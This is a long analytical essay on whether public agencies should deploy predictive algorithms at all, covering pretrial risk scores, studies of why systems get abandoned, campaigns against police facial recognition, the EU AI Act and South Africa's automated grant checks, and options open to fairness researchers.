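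If these figures are even roughly right, refusing to use a model also harms people, including defendants in jail whom an algorithm would have released. Critics who demand proof that an algorithm is harmless should demand the same of judges. The information that only judges have doesn't seem to make most of them more accurate than an algorithm. Narayanan cites a study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang in which only 10% of judges outperformed an algorithm's predictions when they overrode it.

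The simulations have two limits that matter for deployment. First, researchers can't observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. Coston and colleagues describe a way around this using a factor that affects who is released but not how they behave, such as whether a strict or lenient judge happens to hear the case. Second, in the simulations, the algorithm makes the decision. In Virginia, where judges could ignore the score, Stevenson and Doleac found no detectable fall in incarceration.

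A deeper objection is that the simulations compare two ways of choosing whom to jail, when the better policy may be to jail hardly anyone before trial. Stevenson and Mayson support this objection with a survey, from which they judged even short detention too harmful for any existing risk tool to justify. Suppose, for illustration, that people consider a month in jail as bad as being burgled. Jailing ten people for a month then does as much harm as ten burglaries. If each of them had a 20% chance of committing a burglary that month, detaining all ten would prevent only about two. On these assumptions, detention would be worthwhile only for people almost certain to offend.

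Other research suggests that detention does serious harm. Anderson, Cochran and Montes compared the experiences of people jailed before trial with those of convicted prisoners and called pretrial detention "inextricably punitive".

These findings weaken the case for using an algorithm to jail the same number of people more accurately, but not the case for using one to jail fewer people. If a legislature refuses to end pretrial detention, a tool that actually cut jailing by 40% would greatly benefit defendants, even if the remaining detentions were unjust. Reformers could reasonably disagree about whether to accept such a tool, since it might also make those remaining detentions look scientific.

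Barocas and colleagues also object to comparing a model with one person's unaided judgement. They argue that algorithms used for hiring, credit and admissions mostly replace bureaucracies, which adopted written rules, reasons and appeals because individual officials are biased and inconsistent. The fact that people are also hard to understand therefore does not excuse a model that gives no reasons.

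Automation can also remove people's chance to mention something the designers didn't think of. Barocas and colleagues describe software used to assess whether sick people qualified for a carer paid by the state. One question was about foot problems, and an assessor recorded none for one person because that person was an amputee. The software followed fixed rules, but a learned model can leave out relevant facts in the same way. A fair comparison between a model and caseworkers would therefore include the appeals process for each.

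### Better uses of the money

Outperforming the current process isn't enough to justify deploying a model if a third option would work better than both. One such option is reminding defendants of their court dates. Wang and colleagues cite research by Fishbane and others in which reminders reduced failures to appear. A risk score can identify who is likely to miss court, but it can't show that a reminder would help. The welfare office might similarly find that a clearer form prevents more wrong payments than its model detects.

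Where officials do need a prediction, a simple model may be enough. Dressel and Farid found that a basic formula using two facts about a defendant performed almost as well as COMPAS, which had access to 137. A defendant can check two facts much more easily than 137. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, also chose simpler models after finding that complex ones performed only slightly better.

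Officials can also sort people into broad categories by hand. When COVID-19 vaccines were scarce, American authorities prioritized groups such as healthcare workers and the elderly. An algorithm could have ranked everyone by predicted risk of death, but Wang and colleagues prefer what the authorities did. The public could understand and debate the categories, and using them allowed the authorities to reward healthcare workers for the risks they had taken as well as protect the vulnerable.

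Categories set by hand also have failings. Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang found that American housing authorities put veterans ahead of households struggling to pay rent, though helping those households seemed closer to the programme's purpose. Well-organised groups can get included in the rules without anyone explaining why. A model's developers at least have to state what it is meant to predict, which gives critics something specific to challenge.

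When nobody can predict who will do best, an organisation can hold a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. By holding it openly, the organisation would be honest about how little anyone can predict, unlike with the random screen in the first section's hiring example. Wang and colleagues suggest such lotteries for college places and research grants, but say they may not suit decisions such as bail.

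Spending on prediction can also leave less money for the people it is supposed to help. Narayanan reports work by Juan Carlos Perdomo showing that, under certain conditions, a programme does more good by helping more people than by identifying the neediest more accurately. Suppose an employment office has $500,000 for training courses that cost $500 each. It could spend $100,000 on a model and offer 800 places, 60% of them to people in great need. It could instead use a simple rule that costs nothing and offer 1,000 places, 50% to people in great need. The office would reach 480 people in great need with the model and 500 with the rule, and with the rule it would also reach more people who need less help.

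The result depends on the numbers. If the simple rule gave only 40% of places to people in great need, it would reach 400 of them, and the model would be the better purchase. The two options break even at 48%. An agency can estimate these figures before it buys anything, but comparing fairness metrics for two models would not prompt it to do so.

### Procedures that start with the question

In March 2025 the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American advocacy group, found plenty of advice for public agencies on using AI responsibly but a "dearth of guidance" on whether to use it at all. CDT (2025) recommends that agencies compare AI with other options before they build or buy a system, and again as the project develops. At a webinar described in the National Academies' *Improving How State and Local Governments Use AI* (2025), the researcher Nathan McNeese advised agencies to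 begin by asking, "What's the problem?"

Coston and colleagues argue that common ethics checklists, which teams use to confirm they have completed every step needed before release, make deployment the default and encourage people to brush concerns aside. They propose a structured discussion of whether a model is appropriate in the first place. Participants describe the decision and its purpose, examine whether the available data can support a valid prediction, and then consider their concerns about validity alongside other factors, such as efficiency.

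In one exercise from Coston and colleagues, officials consider what they would ask an oracle who knew the future. In child protection, they might ask whether a child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. They then compare that question with the data they have, such as whether someone reports the family again. A neighbour can report a family where no harm has occurred, and a neglected child may never be reported. Poor families and families of colour are also more likely to be reported, whatever the true risk. The exercise lets officials see this mismatch before anyone spends money on a model. Coston and colleagues present their questions as an outline for others to develop with practitioners, so the paper doesn't show whether the discussion changes decisions.

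Wang and colleagues list 27 questions, two to five on each of the seven flaws they identify. Agencies can use the questions when considering a system, and campaigners when challenging one.

Nicole Ozer and Brady Hirsch propose a fuller process for American states in the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026). It has four steps:

1. Before buying or using a system, the agency works with a wide range of residents to identify the problem, and listens to any solutions they prefer that don't involve AI.
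2. It publishes an assessment for public comment, covering evidence that the system works, its possible harms and costs, and the alternatives the agency has considered.
3. It goes ahead only if the evidence shows that the benefits substantially outweigh the harms, giving strong weight to the views of affected people, and explains its decision in public.
4. It evaluates the system within two years and regularly after that, and stops using it if the benefits no longer substantially outweigh the harms.

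The third step is stricter than the break-even calculation for the welfare office, where a small net saving would have been enough. Ozer and Hirsch would also rule out some uses in advance, including predictive policing and AI control over a person's liberty.

States have had little time to act on the proposal, which the Federation of American Scientists published in June 2026, but some already have parts of such a process. Connecticut requires agencies to assess the impact of an AI system before introducing it. New York's 2024 law prohibits agencies from using a system unless an assessment has found it safe and free from discrimination. As Ozer and Hirsch describe it, that standard doesn't require a system to work better than the alternatives, and the invented fraud model could probably meet the part about discrimination.

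California's rules leave larger gaps. Its guidelines on consulting vulnerable communities apply only to generative AI, which produces text or images, so they wouldn't cover a conventional fraud model. Many of the guidelines' provisions are also only recommendations. Another California law requires a yearly inventory of high-risk automated decision systems. The state's technology department reported that there were none, although Ozer and Hirsch say worrying systems in several agencies are publicly known.

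An agency can avoid even a well-designed procedure if it decides whether its own system is risky enough to need one. Ozer and Hirsch therefore recommend a public inventory of every AI system, whatever its risk level, and a right for members of the public to take action when an agency breaks the rules. An applicant could then force the welfare office to carry out the assessment it had skipped, though not to reach a particular answer.

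## What stops systems in practice, and does fairness evidence help?

Few organisations seem to use a formal procedure to decide whether to build a system. For *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) surveyed people who work on AI systems, and most reported no set process for this decision.

Organisations still abandon systems, as Amsterdam did with Smart Check. Researchers use the term "abandonment" whether this happens before or after deployment. The reasons for abandonment can help test the claim that fairness work distracts people from asking whether a system should exist. If that were its main effect, evidence of unequal treatment would rarely help to end a system.

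### Counting abandoned systems

Chappidi and Singh searched the AIAAIC Repository, a public database of incidents and controversies involving AI and algorithms, which had 2,109 entries in October 2025. They looked for words such as "termination" and "withdrawal" in its records of how system owners had responded, and found 143 entries. They removed 52, including cases where the owner had only updated the system or had later brought it back. That left 91 cases of abandonment, about 4% of the database.

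Owners had already deployed 77 of the 91 systems. Ethical concerns contributed to the decision in 81 cases, and 41 of those involved bias or discrimination. Privacy and security came up equally often.

The survey's results were very different. Its 28 respondents described 12 projects that their organisations had abandoned and five more that they thought their organisations should have abandoned. Ethical concerns figured in only three of these 17 cases. Problems with data and models were the most common reason, followed by shortages of money, time or expertise. In one of the five projects that continued, a respondent had warned that a tool for extracting details from leases might produce false ones, but the client "favored an AI-integrated solution first".

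Discrimination was listed as a reason for abandoning only one of the 12 projects. That project's developers wanted to identify high-risk labour operations, apparently on fishing vessels, but had no way to measure what they were trying to predict, so they might well have given up even without concerns about discrimination.

The two sources differ so much largely because of how cases get into them. A project that a company drops quietly for lack of money causes no incident, so it never reaches the database. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 abandoned systems, organisations drop 900 quietly, and ethical concerns play a part in 90 of those decisions. The other 100 end after bad publicity, and ethical concerns play a part in 90 of those too. A researcher who relies on news reports will see only the second group and conclude that ethical concerns matter in 90% of cases, when the true figure is 18%.

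The survey, by contrast, may understate how often discrimination is a concern. Chappidi and Singh recruited volunteers through professional networks, and many of the projects they described could hardly have discriminated against anyone. One, for example, summarised notifications for software engineers. A survey of people who build welfare or policing systems might find discrimination mentioned much more often.

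Neither source shows whether evidence of bias makes abandonment more likely. Bias figured in 45% of the 91 abandoned systems, but Chappidi and Singh didn't compare this with the rate among the database's other 2,000 or so entries. If that rate were also 45%, there would be no sign that bias had made a difference.

### Why governments cancel systems

Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, studied only public-sector systems, which are closer to the ones that critics of fairness work worry about. In 2020 they asked experts and searched public documents to find automated systems that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused, cancelled or banned. They found 61 and recorded the factors behind each decision. Most decisions had several factors, so the numbers in the table add up to more than 61.

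| Factor in the decision | Number of systems |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness, bias or discrimination | 13 |
| Critical review by a government body | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |

When governments cancelled systems, they cited doubts about effectiveness more than twice as often as concerns about privacy or fairness. The 13 cases attributed to those concerns understate the influence of bias, because protesters and journalists often raised it too. Redden and colleagues also count 13 American cities that banned facial recognition over concerns about bias and inaccuracy. Still, a fairness toolkit provides no evidence about whether a system works, and doubt about that was the most common reason for cancellation.

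Governments also tended to act late. They cancelled 31 of the 61 systems after putting them into use, and only 12 during development or after a pilot. The other 18 cases were bans or moratoriums imposed in advance, mostly on facial recognition. Australia's "robodebt" system, which wrongly told thousands of people they had been overpaid benefits, ran for nearly four years despite official reviews, press coverage and legal challenges. The German state of Baden-Württemberg did better with PRECOBS, a predictive policing system, by inviting outside researchers to evaluate a trial. Their findings helped the state decide against the system.

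Redden and colleagues could find only cases that left some public trace, so their list shares some of the incident database's bias. An agency embarrassed by a failed project has good reason not to announce that it ended the project.

### How campaigns succeed

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examines how outsiders get a system stopped, using 40 systems that people had campaigned against. At least one owner had abandoned 24 of them (60%). The researchers chose cases for their variety and for the amount of public information about them, so 60% is not a typical success rate.

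They divide a campaign into six stages, which can overlap, repeat or occur in a different order. A predictive policing pilot in Pittsburgh went through all of them:

1. Discovery: people learn that a system exists or that it causes harm. Pittsburgh began its pilot in February 2017, but the public found out only in October 2018, when researchers at Carnegie Mellon University published a paper about it.
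2. Diagnosis: critics gather evidence. Students at the university requested public records, which revealed that nobody had meaningfully consulted the communities that the police were using the system on.
3. Dissemination: critics spread the word. In June 2020, amid the protests over the murder of George Floyd, the students formed a coalition and collected about 3,600 signatures.
4. Dialogue: the owner responds. Pittsburgh said the pilot had ended.
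5. Decision: someone with authority repairs the system, abandons it or leaves it alone. The city council voted in September 2020 to ban predictive policing.
6. Death: the owner stops using the system and deals, or fails to deal, with the harm it has already done.

The students won without using a fairness metric. They objected to the system's purpose and to the secrecy around it, and their campaign grew when policing became a national issue.

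Fairness evidence can matter a great deal at the diagnosis stage. Johnson and colleagues found that large audits were highly effective at getting systems abandoned. Their main example is *Gender Shades*, which many organisations cited when they later restricted facial recognition.

Evidence of a disparity in one system can help to end another. Oregon's child-welfare agency had spent four years piloting a tool that predicted maltreatment. It decided to stop two weeks after an Associated Press investigation reported a racial gap that researchers had found in Allegheny County's screening tool, which had inspired Oregon's. US Senator Ron Wyden had also asked the agency about racial bias before it made the decision. The timing strongly suggests that the finding contributed, although the agency may also have had undisclosed reasons.

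Outsiders often can't carry out such an audit because they have neither the model nor the data. In Missouri, legal aid organisations and researchers got around this by asking home-care nurses to fill in assessments for 1,200 patients, which let them estimate how the state's proposed algorithm would change people's care. They could do this before the algorithm harmed anyone because the state had published its plans.

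Publicity had the biggest effect on how quickly systems were stopped. Consumer products were stopped faster than systems that organisations use on other people, because consumers at least know they are using the product. The National Eating Disorders Association in the US shut down a chatbot within days of a viral post about its harmful advice. Going to court took years. In Idaho, lawyers for people whose home-care benefits an algorithm had cut spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on expert advice before the state settled.

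### Disparities as a reason to stop

This evidence counts against the strongest version of the distraction claim. Measured disparities have helped to stop systems, so fairness work can lead people to ask whether a system should exist. It has mostly done so after deployment, and when people outside the organisation used the results to pressure it.

The distraction claim remains more plausible for fairness work inside organisations. An engineer who finds a disparity usually has the job of fixing it, while a campaigner can use the same finding to demand that the system end. In Amsterdam, the city got a good result after reweighting, which helped the project continue. Some practitioners in Chappidi and Singh's survey wanted to stop a project and could not, which suggests that better evidence wouldn't always have been enough without someone who had the authority to act on it.

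Critics can also reply that campaigners would have found other arguments if nobody had measured disparities, as Pittsburgh's students did. But in Oregon, the senator asked about racial bias, and a general objection to prediction might not have attracted the same attention. Nobody knows how many of the 41 abandoned systems in the incident database would have been kept without the evidence of bias.

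### Police facial recognition since 2020

The best-known withdrawals came in June 2020, during the protests over George Floyd's murder. IBM said it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition, and Amazon announced a one-year pause on police use of its Rekognition software. Microsoft then said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until a federal law regulated it.

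Measured disparities were part of the reason. The Associated Press reported that civil rights activists and employees had pressed the companies to stop selling the software to police because it can misidentify people with darker skin. But *Gender Shades* had been public for more than two years, and the products had since improved. The protests explain much better why three companies acted within days of one another.

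Campaigners doubted that Amazon's pause would last. Evan Greer of the advocacy group Fight for the Future told Fortune (2020) that the pause was "nothing more than a public relations stunt". Greer predicted that Amazon would spend the year making the software more accurate, and therefore better at surveillance, and then lobby for weak regulation.

In May 2021, Amazon officially extended its one-year pause on sales to police "until further notice", as reported in Reuters' *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021). It gave no reason. In 2024 its executives still maintained that they had kept their word, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*. But in a British lawsuit, a former employee, Charles Forrest, alleges that Amazon sold Rekognition services to police in the UK.

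The pause also covers only police departments that want to compare faces in criminal investigations, so it doesn't apply to armies. When Computer Weekly asked the FBI how it used Rekognition and whether it had access to the facial recognition features, the agency declined to comment. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition*, the Guardian reported in November 2026 that the Israeli military had uploaded 3.5 million photographs to Amazon's cloud in early 2024 to analyse images of Palestinians. The Guardian based its report on leaked documents and military sources. Amazon's cloud division said that it cannot see what customers do with its services. The documents don't establish that the software led to any particular arrest, as Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition*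 points out.

Rekognition remains on sale. In April 2026 Amazon closed two features, for streaming video and for analysing images in bulk, to new customers, but AWS's *Amazon Rekognition feature availability changes* says the others are unaffected. IBM has returned to the field in a limited way. In 2023 The Verge reported that IBM had signed a contract with the British government for a biometrics platform that would match faces for police and immigration officials. IBM said the platform was not for mass surveillance.

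These pledges were voluntary, so the companies can narrow or withdraw them. Congress could set firmer limits but has yet to do so. In September 2026 some of its members revived a bill that would stop federal agencies from using biometric systems without its explicit authorisation (Kimery, 2026, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*). Regulators can already bind individual companies. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition because of the risks to its customers.

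### How abandoned systems return

A system can also survive after a customer abandons it, because the decision binds only that customer. PredPol, a company that sold predictive policing software, lost contracts in cities such as Los Angeles and Palo Alto, but public records showed that dozens of other American cities were using its product. The company then renamed itself Geolitica and replaced its slogan, "The Predictive Policing Company", with "Data-Driven Community Policing". In 2023 SoundThinking, another police technology company, acquired some of Geolitica's intellectual property, and SoundThinking still maintains versions of the algorithms.

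Other systems return because the reason for stopping them no longer applies. Several of Chappidi and Singh's respondents expected their organisations to revisit abandoned projects, one of them when there was "more time". Others said their organisations had stopped building a system because it was cheaper or easier to buy a similar tool, so they had not abandoned the idea itself. The researchers also excluded incidents where the owner had changed the system and then reintroduced it. HireVue, for instance, removed facial analysis from its hiring software and kept selling the rest.

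Why a system was stopped therefore affects how easily it can come back. A vendor can meet an objection to unequal error rates by adjusting a cut-off, but not an objection to police making such predictions at all. If the model didn't work, the vendor has to build a better one, which is possible but usually much harder than adjusting a cut-off.

Ending a system doesn't undo its past decisions, and Johnson and colleagues found that most owners never reconsidered them. Employers did not look again at the applicants their software had rejected, and Oregon did not reopen closed investigations. When Arkansas lost in court over an algorithm that had cut disabled people's home care, it paid $460,000 to three plaintiffs, while hundreds of others with similar cuts got nothing. The algorithm's supplier paid nothing towards the settlement.

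### Legal limits that don't depend on fairness metrics

A law can forbid a use of AI however equally the system treats people. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has done this since February 2025. Its prohibitions include:

- predicting whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits
- scoring people on their behaviour or characteristics in ways that lead to unjustified or disproportionate treatment
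- inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build a recognition database
- live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions such as searching for a missing person or a suspect in certain serious crimes.

Equal error rates don't exempt a company from these rules, but the wording leaves room for argument. A police force may say that its prediction isn't based "solely" on profiling because it also relies on past convictions.

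The Act allows most hiring and welfare systems but classes them as high-risk, which brings duties such as checking data for bias and providing human oversight. These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) sets out the changes. The amendment also added a prohibition on apps that create fake nude images of real people.

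The EU has delayed the part of the law in which fairness testing would matter most, while keeping and extending its outright bans. Chappidi and Singh note that the cost of complying with high-risk rules can discourage organisations from building a system. For hiring and welfare software, the delay removes that deterrent for 16 months.

Courts have also stopped systems under laws that were not written with algorithms in mind. In 2020 a Dutch court stopped SyRI, a government system for detecting welfare fraud, because it violated the right to privacy. American courts ruled against the home-care algorithms in Arkansas and Idaho on grounds of administrative procedure and due process, the right to fair treatment by the state. The judges didn't need to know whether the systems made more mistakes about one group than another.

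A South African case involves far more people. In 2020 the government introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant, now worth 370 rand (about $23) a month, for people with no income and no other grant. Regulations passed in April 2022 required people to apply online and in many cases made the result of automated checks final. The system checked applicants against government databases and their bank accounts for income. According to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022. The government had estimated that 18.3 million people were in the target group, so the grant was reaching less than a third of them.

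One problem was that the system could treat any bank deposit as income, including a loan or money the applicant was holding for someone else. This is a failure of validity, and a fairness metric would not reveal it if such deposits were equally common in every group.

The Institute for Economic Justice (a think tank) and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged the regulations. In January 2025 the High Court declared several of them unconstitutional and invalid, including those that authorised the bank and database checks. It found that accepting only online applications affected the rights to social security and equality. Toolkits would miss the kind of unfairness behind the equality finding, because people who can't get online never apply and so don't appear in the data that an analyst would use to compare groups.

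The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal scheduled the hearing for 25 August 2026. In South Africa an appeal normally suspends the order it challenges, so the High Court's ruling did not by itself end the automated checks.

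## What can fairness researchers do in response?

Fairness researchers can't cancel a government's contract or strike down a regulation, as politicians and courts did in the cases above, but they control what they measure, what they say their results prove, and which projects they work on. Critics and a growing number of researchers have proposed changes to all three.

### Claiming less for a metric

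The easiest change is to treat fairness metrics as diagnostics and to state alongside each result what it doesn't show. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights asked Hilde Weerts of Eindhoven University of Technology, a current maintainer of the Fairlearn toolkit (Fairlearn, *About Us*), how far fairness metrics overlap with the legal test for discrimination. Weerts (2026) concludes in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* that metrics and technical fixes are never enough to detect or prevent discrimination.

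Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without an objective justification. A metric can help to measure the disadvantage, if the analyst compares the right outcome, groups and population. To justify the disadvantage, an organisation must then show that:

- its aim is legitimate
- the practice actually helps to achieve that aim
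- no less intrusive means would do
- the benefits are in reasonable proportion to the harm.

The less intrusive means need not involve an algorithm. Weerts adds that an alternative can count as reasonable even if it costs slightly more or works slightly less well. Under discrimination law, an unequal selection rate can therefore raise the question of whether to use a model at all. This question arises only if there is a disparity. The hypothetical fraud model flagged 970 honest people, but because they were split equally between two groups, a discrimination lawyer would have no reason to ask about alternatives.

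Researchers can also claim less by leaving out numbers they can't support. According to Weerts, an agency that knows the true outcomes only for people it has investigated can't reliably estimate its model's error rates without further assumptions. An honest fairness report on such a model might include selection rates and a statement that the error rates are unknown.

Weerts also interviewed 14 data professionals in the Dutch public and semi-public sector. All of them compared selection rates and, where possible, error rates between groups, but none used any of the hundreds of published debiasing methods. Fairlearn's developers began with an algorithm for reducing unfairness, but shifted their attention to measurement and worked examples after finding that practitioners usually had more basic problems to solve first.

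This response answers the charge that fairness work makes bad systems look legitimate. A company can't easily present a result as proof that its model works if the first line of the report says it isn't, though it can still try, as HireVue did when it called its auditor's single case representative. Some of Weerts's interviewees describe the harm in everyday language before they choose a metric, and the Institute's own guidance, *Samenvatting Onderzoek kwantitatieve methoden om algoritmische discriminatie te meten en te voorkomen* (College voor de Rechten van de Mens, 2026), recommends the same order. Describing the harm this way, for example by stating how many honest people will get a home visit, makes a result harder to misuse than reporting a pass mark does.

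More caution could also mean less testing. Interviewees told Weerts that some organisations don't test at all because they fear for their reputation. If researchers add that a good result proves little, managers will have even less reason to pay for a test. Several interviewees also felt that organisations left too much of the judgement about proportionality to developers, and adding caveats doesn't settle who should make it instead.

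### Studying the whole office

Researchers can also study the institution that uses the model. Narayanan proposes studying "algorithmic bureaucracies" and divides their work into setting goals, making policy and deciding individual cases. In a traditional welfare office, policy sorts people into categories, and caseworkers apply it with some discretion. When the office adopts a model, software takes over much of the policy, and people and machines share the individual decisions.

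Researchers would spend less time adjusting the model and more time studying the process around it. Narayanan's suggestions include measuring the cost of human oversight and appeals, since a slightly more accurate model may not be worth having if staff can no longer explain its decisions. Researchers could also test changes that don't alter the model, such as an employer's outreach to groups that rarely apply. Economists and computer scientists have studied such changes much less than the trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

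Discretion matters because no policy covers every case. Narayanan describes a post that Viana Ferguson, a Facebook moderator, thought plainly racist. It showed a Black child in a white family, under a caption about every home needing a pet. Ferguson couldn't persuade a manager to remove it, because the rules didn't cover an insult that depended on the picture and the caption together. Software that rigidly follows its training can fail the same way, and comparing average error rates is unlikely to reveal the failure.

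Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, starts further back. Green calls the usual approach "formal" because it examines a single decision in isolation, and proposes a "substantive" approach with three steps:

1. Diagnose the inequality. Do the differences in the data reflect a social hierarchy, and does the decision make that hierarchy worse?
2. If so, look for reforms that reduce the differences before the decision (a relational response) or reduce the harm to people who come off badly in it (a structural response).
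3. Only then ask whether an algorithm could help with those reforms.

If the answer to both questions in the first step is no, Green accepts the ordinary fairness methods.

Green applies the steps to pretrial detention. Even with a perfectly accurate risk score, courts would jail a larger share of Black defendants, because poverty and discrimination have contributed to higher rates of reoffending among them. A relational response would tackle those causes, for example through education, welfare and housing. A structural response would detain fewer people or offer high-risk defendants support. Green reports that several places stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies and observed no rise in reoffending.

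Chouldechova's arithmetic shows how a structural response can make the impossibility result matter less, though the "escape" in Green's title doesn't overturn it. In the earlier example, a high-risk rating added ten months to a penalty, and people who would not have reoffended served two months more on average in one group than in the other. If a legislature cut the ten months to one, the gap would fall to about six days, with no change to the model.

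Narayanan and Green both answer the critics who say fairness work ignores what happens around the model, but they differ on the decision to deploy. Narayanan asks how to design algorithmic bureaucracies, and a researcher who starts with that question could take the algorithm for granted. Green treats the algorithm as optional until the third step.

Computer scientists can reasonably object that neither programme is their job. Reforming housing takes decades, and a researcher with a three-month contract can't change the penal code. Studying an office also requires access to staff and records, which its managers may refuse. Narayanan accepts part of this objection, and thinks disputes over how much inequality a company or government must correct belong in democratic politics. Scholars could still try to change public opinion, which Narayanan says the fairness community has generally avoided.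 The wider approach may be most useful for choosing what to study. For example, a researcher who can't reform bail can still compare a risk score with text-message reminders instead of with another risk score.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

Toolkits could include conditions under which the user should stop. Question sets such as the Situate AI Guidebook already help public agencies discuss a proposal early, but a toolkit reaches the engineer who is building the system. Chappidi and Singh compiled reasons for not building from academic papers, journalism and industry reports. Several are technical enough for a toolkit to list before it calculates anything: the team may be unable to measure what it wants to predict, lack trustworthy labels or enough data, or be unable to run an evaluation. When a group is too small for a reliable error rate, a toolkit could also show the range of plausible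 values instead of a single figure.

In its guidance, the Dutch College voor de Rechten van de Mens advises organisations to leave out a variable when the statistics are uncertain. Under the same guidance, an organisation may not use an algorithm that selects too many people from a protected group without justification if nobody can find a solution.

Teams that set a stopping point also need rules for restarting, because organisations often return to abandoned projects when they have more time or money. A team could record why it stopped and what evidence would change the decision. The table gives some possible rules.

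| Reason for stopping | Would justify reopening | Would not |
|---|---|---|
| No trustworthy labels | Results from a random sample of cases | A newer algorithm trained on the old labels |
| No better than the current process | A trial in which it does better | A better fairness result |
| Unjustified over-selection of a protected group | Evidence that the team has removed the cause | A new cut-off that only evens out the numbers |
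| No authority to judge people this way | A public decision by elected representatives | Higher accuracy |

Such rules also protect good projects. Chappidi and Singh point out that abandonment can be a loss when a well-designed system would have helped people. If a team writes down why it abandoned a project, a later team can check whether the obstacle still exists.

This would answer the complaint that toolkits assume someone will build the model. But software can't make anyone stop, and some practitioners who already run every metric without thinking could click past a warning just as easily. Weerts's interviewees also said that existing assessments take a long time, sometimes years, and that some questions seem irrelevant to the case at hand, which encourages people to treat the assessments as a checklist. A few firm conditions would therefore probably work better than another long questionnaire,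 especially if a named manager had to sign a written reason for overriding any of them.

### Measuring to expose or rebut

Measurement can also help people who want a system gone. *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (Abebe, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) describes four ways computing research can support deeper reform, and a risk of each.

Research can serve as a diagnostic by measuring a problem. Latanya Sweeney, for example, found that searches for first names common among African Americans were more likely to bring up advertisements about arrest records. But an organisation may start working towards the measure itself, as some employers did with the four-fifths rule. People may also mistake measuring a problem for solving it, even though Americans, for instance, already know the extent of homelessness and have not agreed to end it.

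Computing can act as a formalizer, forcing people to say exactly what they want. Suppose an office can subsidise only one of two households, and the subsidy would cut the first household's risk of financial ruin from 50% to 20%, or the second's from 90% to 80%. The office should help the first if it wants as few ruined households as possible, but the second if it wants to protect whoever is worst off. Abebe and colleagues report that switching between two reasonable goals like these can completely reverse the order in which households get help. Writing the goal down lets the public debate it, but officials may choose whichever goal suits the data they have.

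Research can serve as a rebuttal by showing what technology can't do. American immigration authorities planned to use an algorithm to judge whether visa applicants would become "positively contributing" members of society. A group of computing scholars wrote that no computational method could reliably assess such traits, and the authorities later dropped the plan. The impossibility result is also a rebuttal, since it rules out a whole class of solutions. But an agency told that its tool doesn't work may respond by fixing the tool. Kevin Haggerty warned of this in the debate over security cameras, asking whether critics who called the cameras ineffective would be happy with effective ones.

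The fourth role is synecdoche, in which a part stands for the whole. Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality* is about poverty, but it probably reached more readers because it approached the subject through algorithms. Readers may, however, blame the software and overlook the poverty. When the press reported that Finnish prisoners were labelling data for an AI company, some critics pointed out that cheap prison labour was not new.

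In these roles, researchers answer the distraction critique by using fairness metrics to raise the larger question of whether to deploy a system at all, as *Gender Shades* did for police use of face recognition. But researchers don't control how others respond to their findings. Microsoft and IBM responded to *Gender Shades* by improving their products, and several cities responded by banning police from using face recognition. A researcher who thinks a system should not exist could reduce the risk that their findings lead only to a better product by saying so in the paper that reports the disparity, and by explaining which objections would remain if the disparity disappeared.

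### Refusing the work, or setting terms

Some researchers would go further and decline to do the work. The psychologist Donald Campbell wrote in 1979 that researchers on public programmes "should refuse to use our skills in ad hominem research". He meant research that judges individual welfare recipients, and wanted researchers to evaluate policies for helping them instead. The Feminist Data Manifest-No, a 2019 declaration by a group of scholars, pairs its refusals of harmful data practices with commitments to better ones. At the fairness community's conference in 2020, Solon Barocas and others organised a session called "When Not to Design, Build, or Deploy".

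Refusing to take part is the most direct response to the legitimacy critique, because a company can't advertise an audit that nobody carried out. Someone else might then do the work less well, but an expert who takes part may also make the project more likely to go ahead by reassuring managers and politicians.

Researchers can compare these two effects. Suppose a city's caseworkers wrongly investigate 600 people a year. Using a model built by a careless team would raise that number to 1,000, while using one built by a careful researcher would raise it to 800.

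| | Chance that the city launches the model | Extra wrongful investigations if it does | Expected extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher refuses | 40% | 400 | 160 |
| Researcher joins | 90% | 200 | 180 |

Here the researcher does slightly more harm by joining, despite building a much better model. If the city had a 60% chance of launching the model anyway, refusing would lead to 240 extra wrongful investigations and joining would be better. With these error figures, joining is worse whenever it more than doubles the chance of a launch.

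The argument that a careless researcher would replace a careful one who refuses is strongest when the project is certain to go ahead, and weakest when officials are waiting for an expert's approval. In Amsterdam, the pilot's manager said the team could continue because the reweighted model was fair, which suggests that such approval can matter. If a careful researcher's model would do better than the caseworkers, a comparison of outcomes favours joining the project. That comparison leaves out objections of principle, such as the belief that the state has no right to profile claimants, however well the model performs.

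A single refusal may go unnoticed, whereas the scholars who wrote to the immigration authorities publicly used their expertise to oppose a project. Refusing is also easier for a tenured professor than for an employee who could lose a job or a visa.

Researchers can take a middle course by setting conditions. They might ask for access to the whole decision process, the right to publish, and a written agreement on which results would end the project. Managers' answers are informative, since an office that rejects the last condition has probably already decided to deploy. These conditions are hard to enforce because, once the contract is signed, the office can use the researcher's name while it delays the data or disputes the results.

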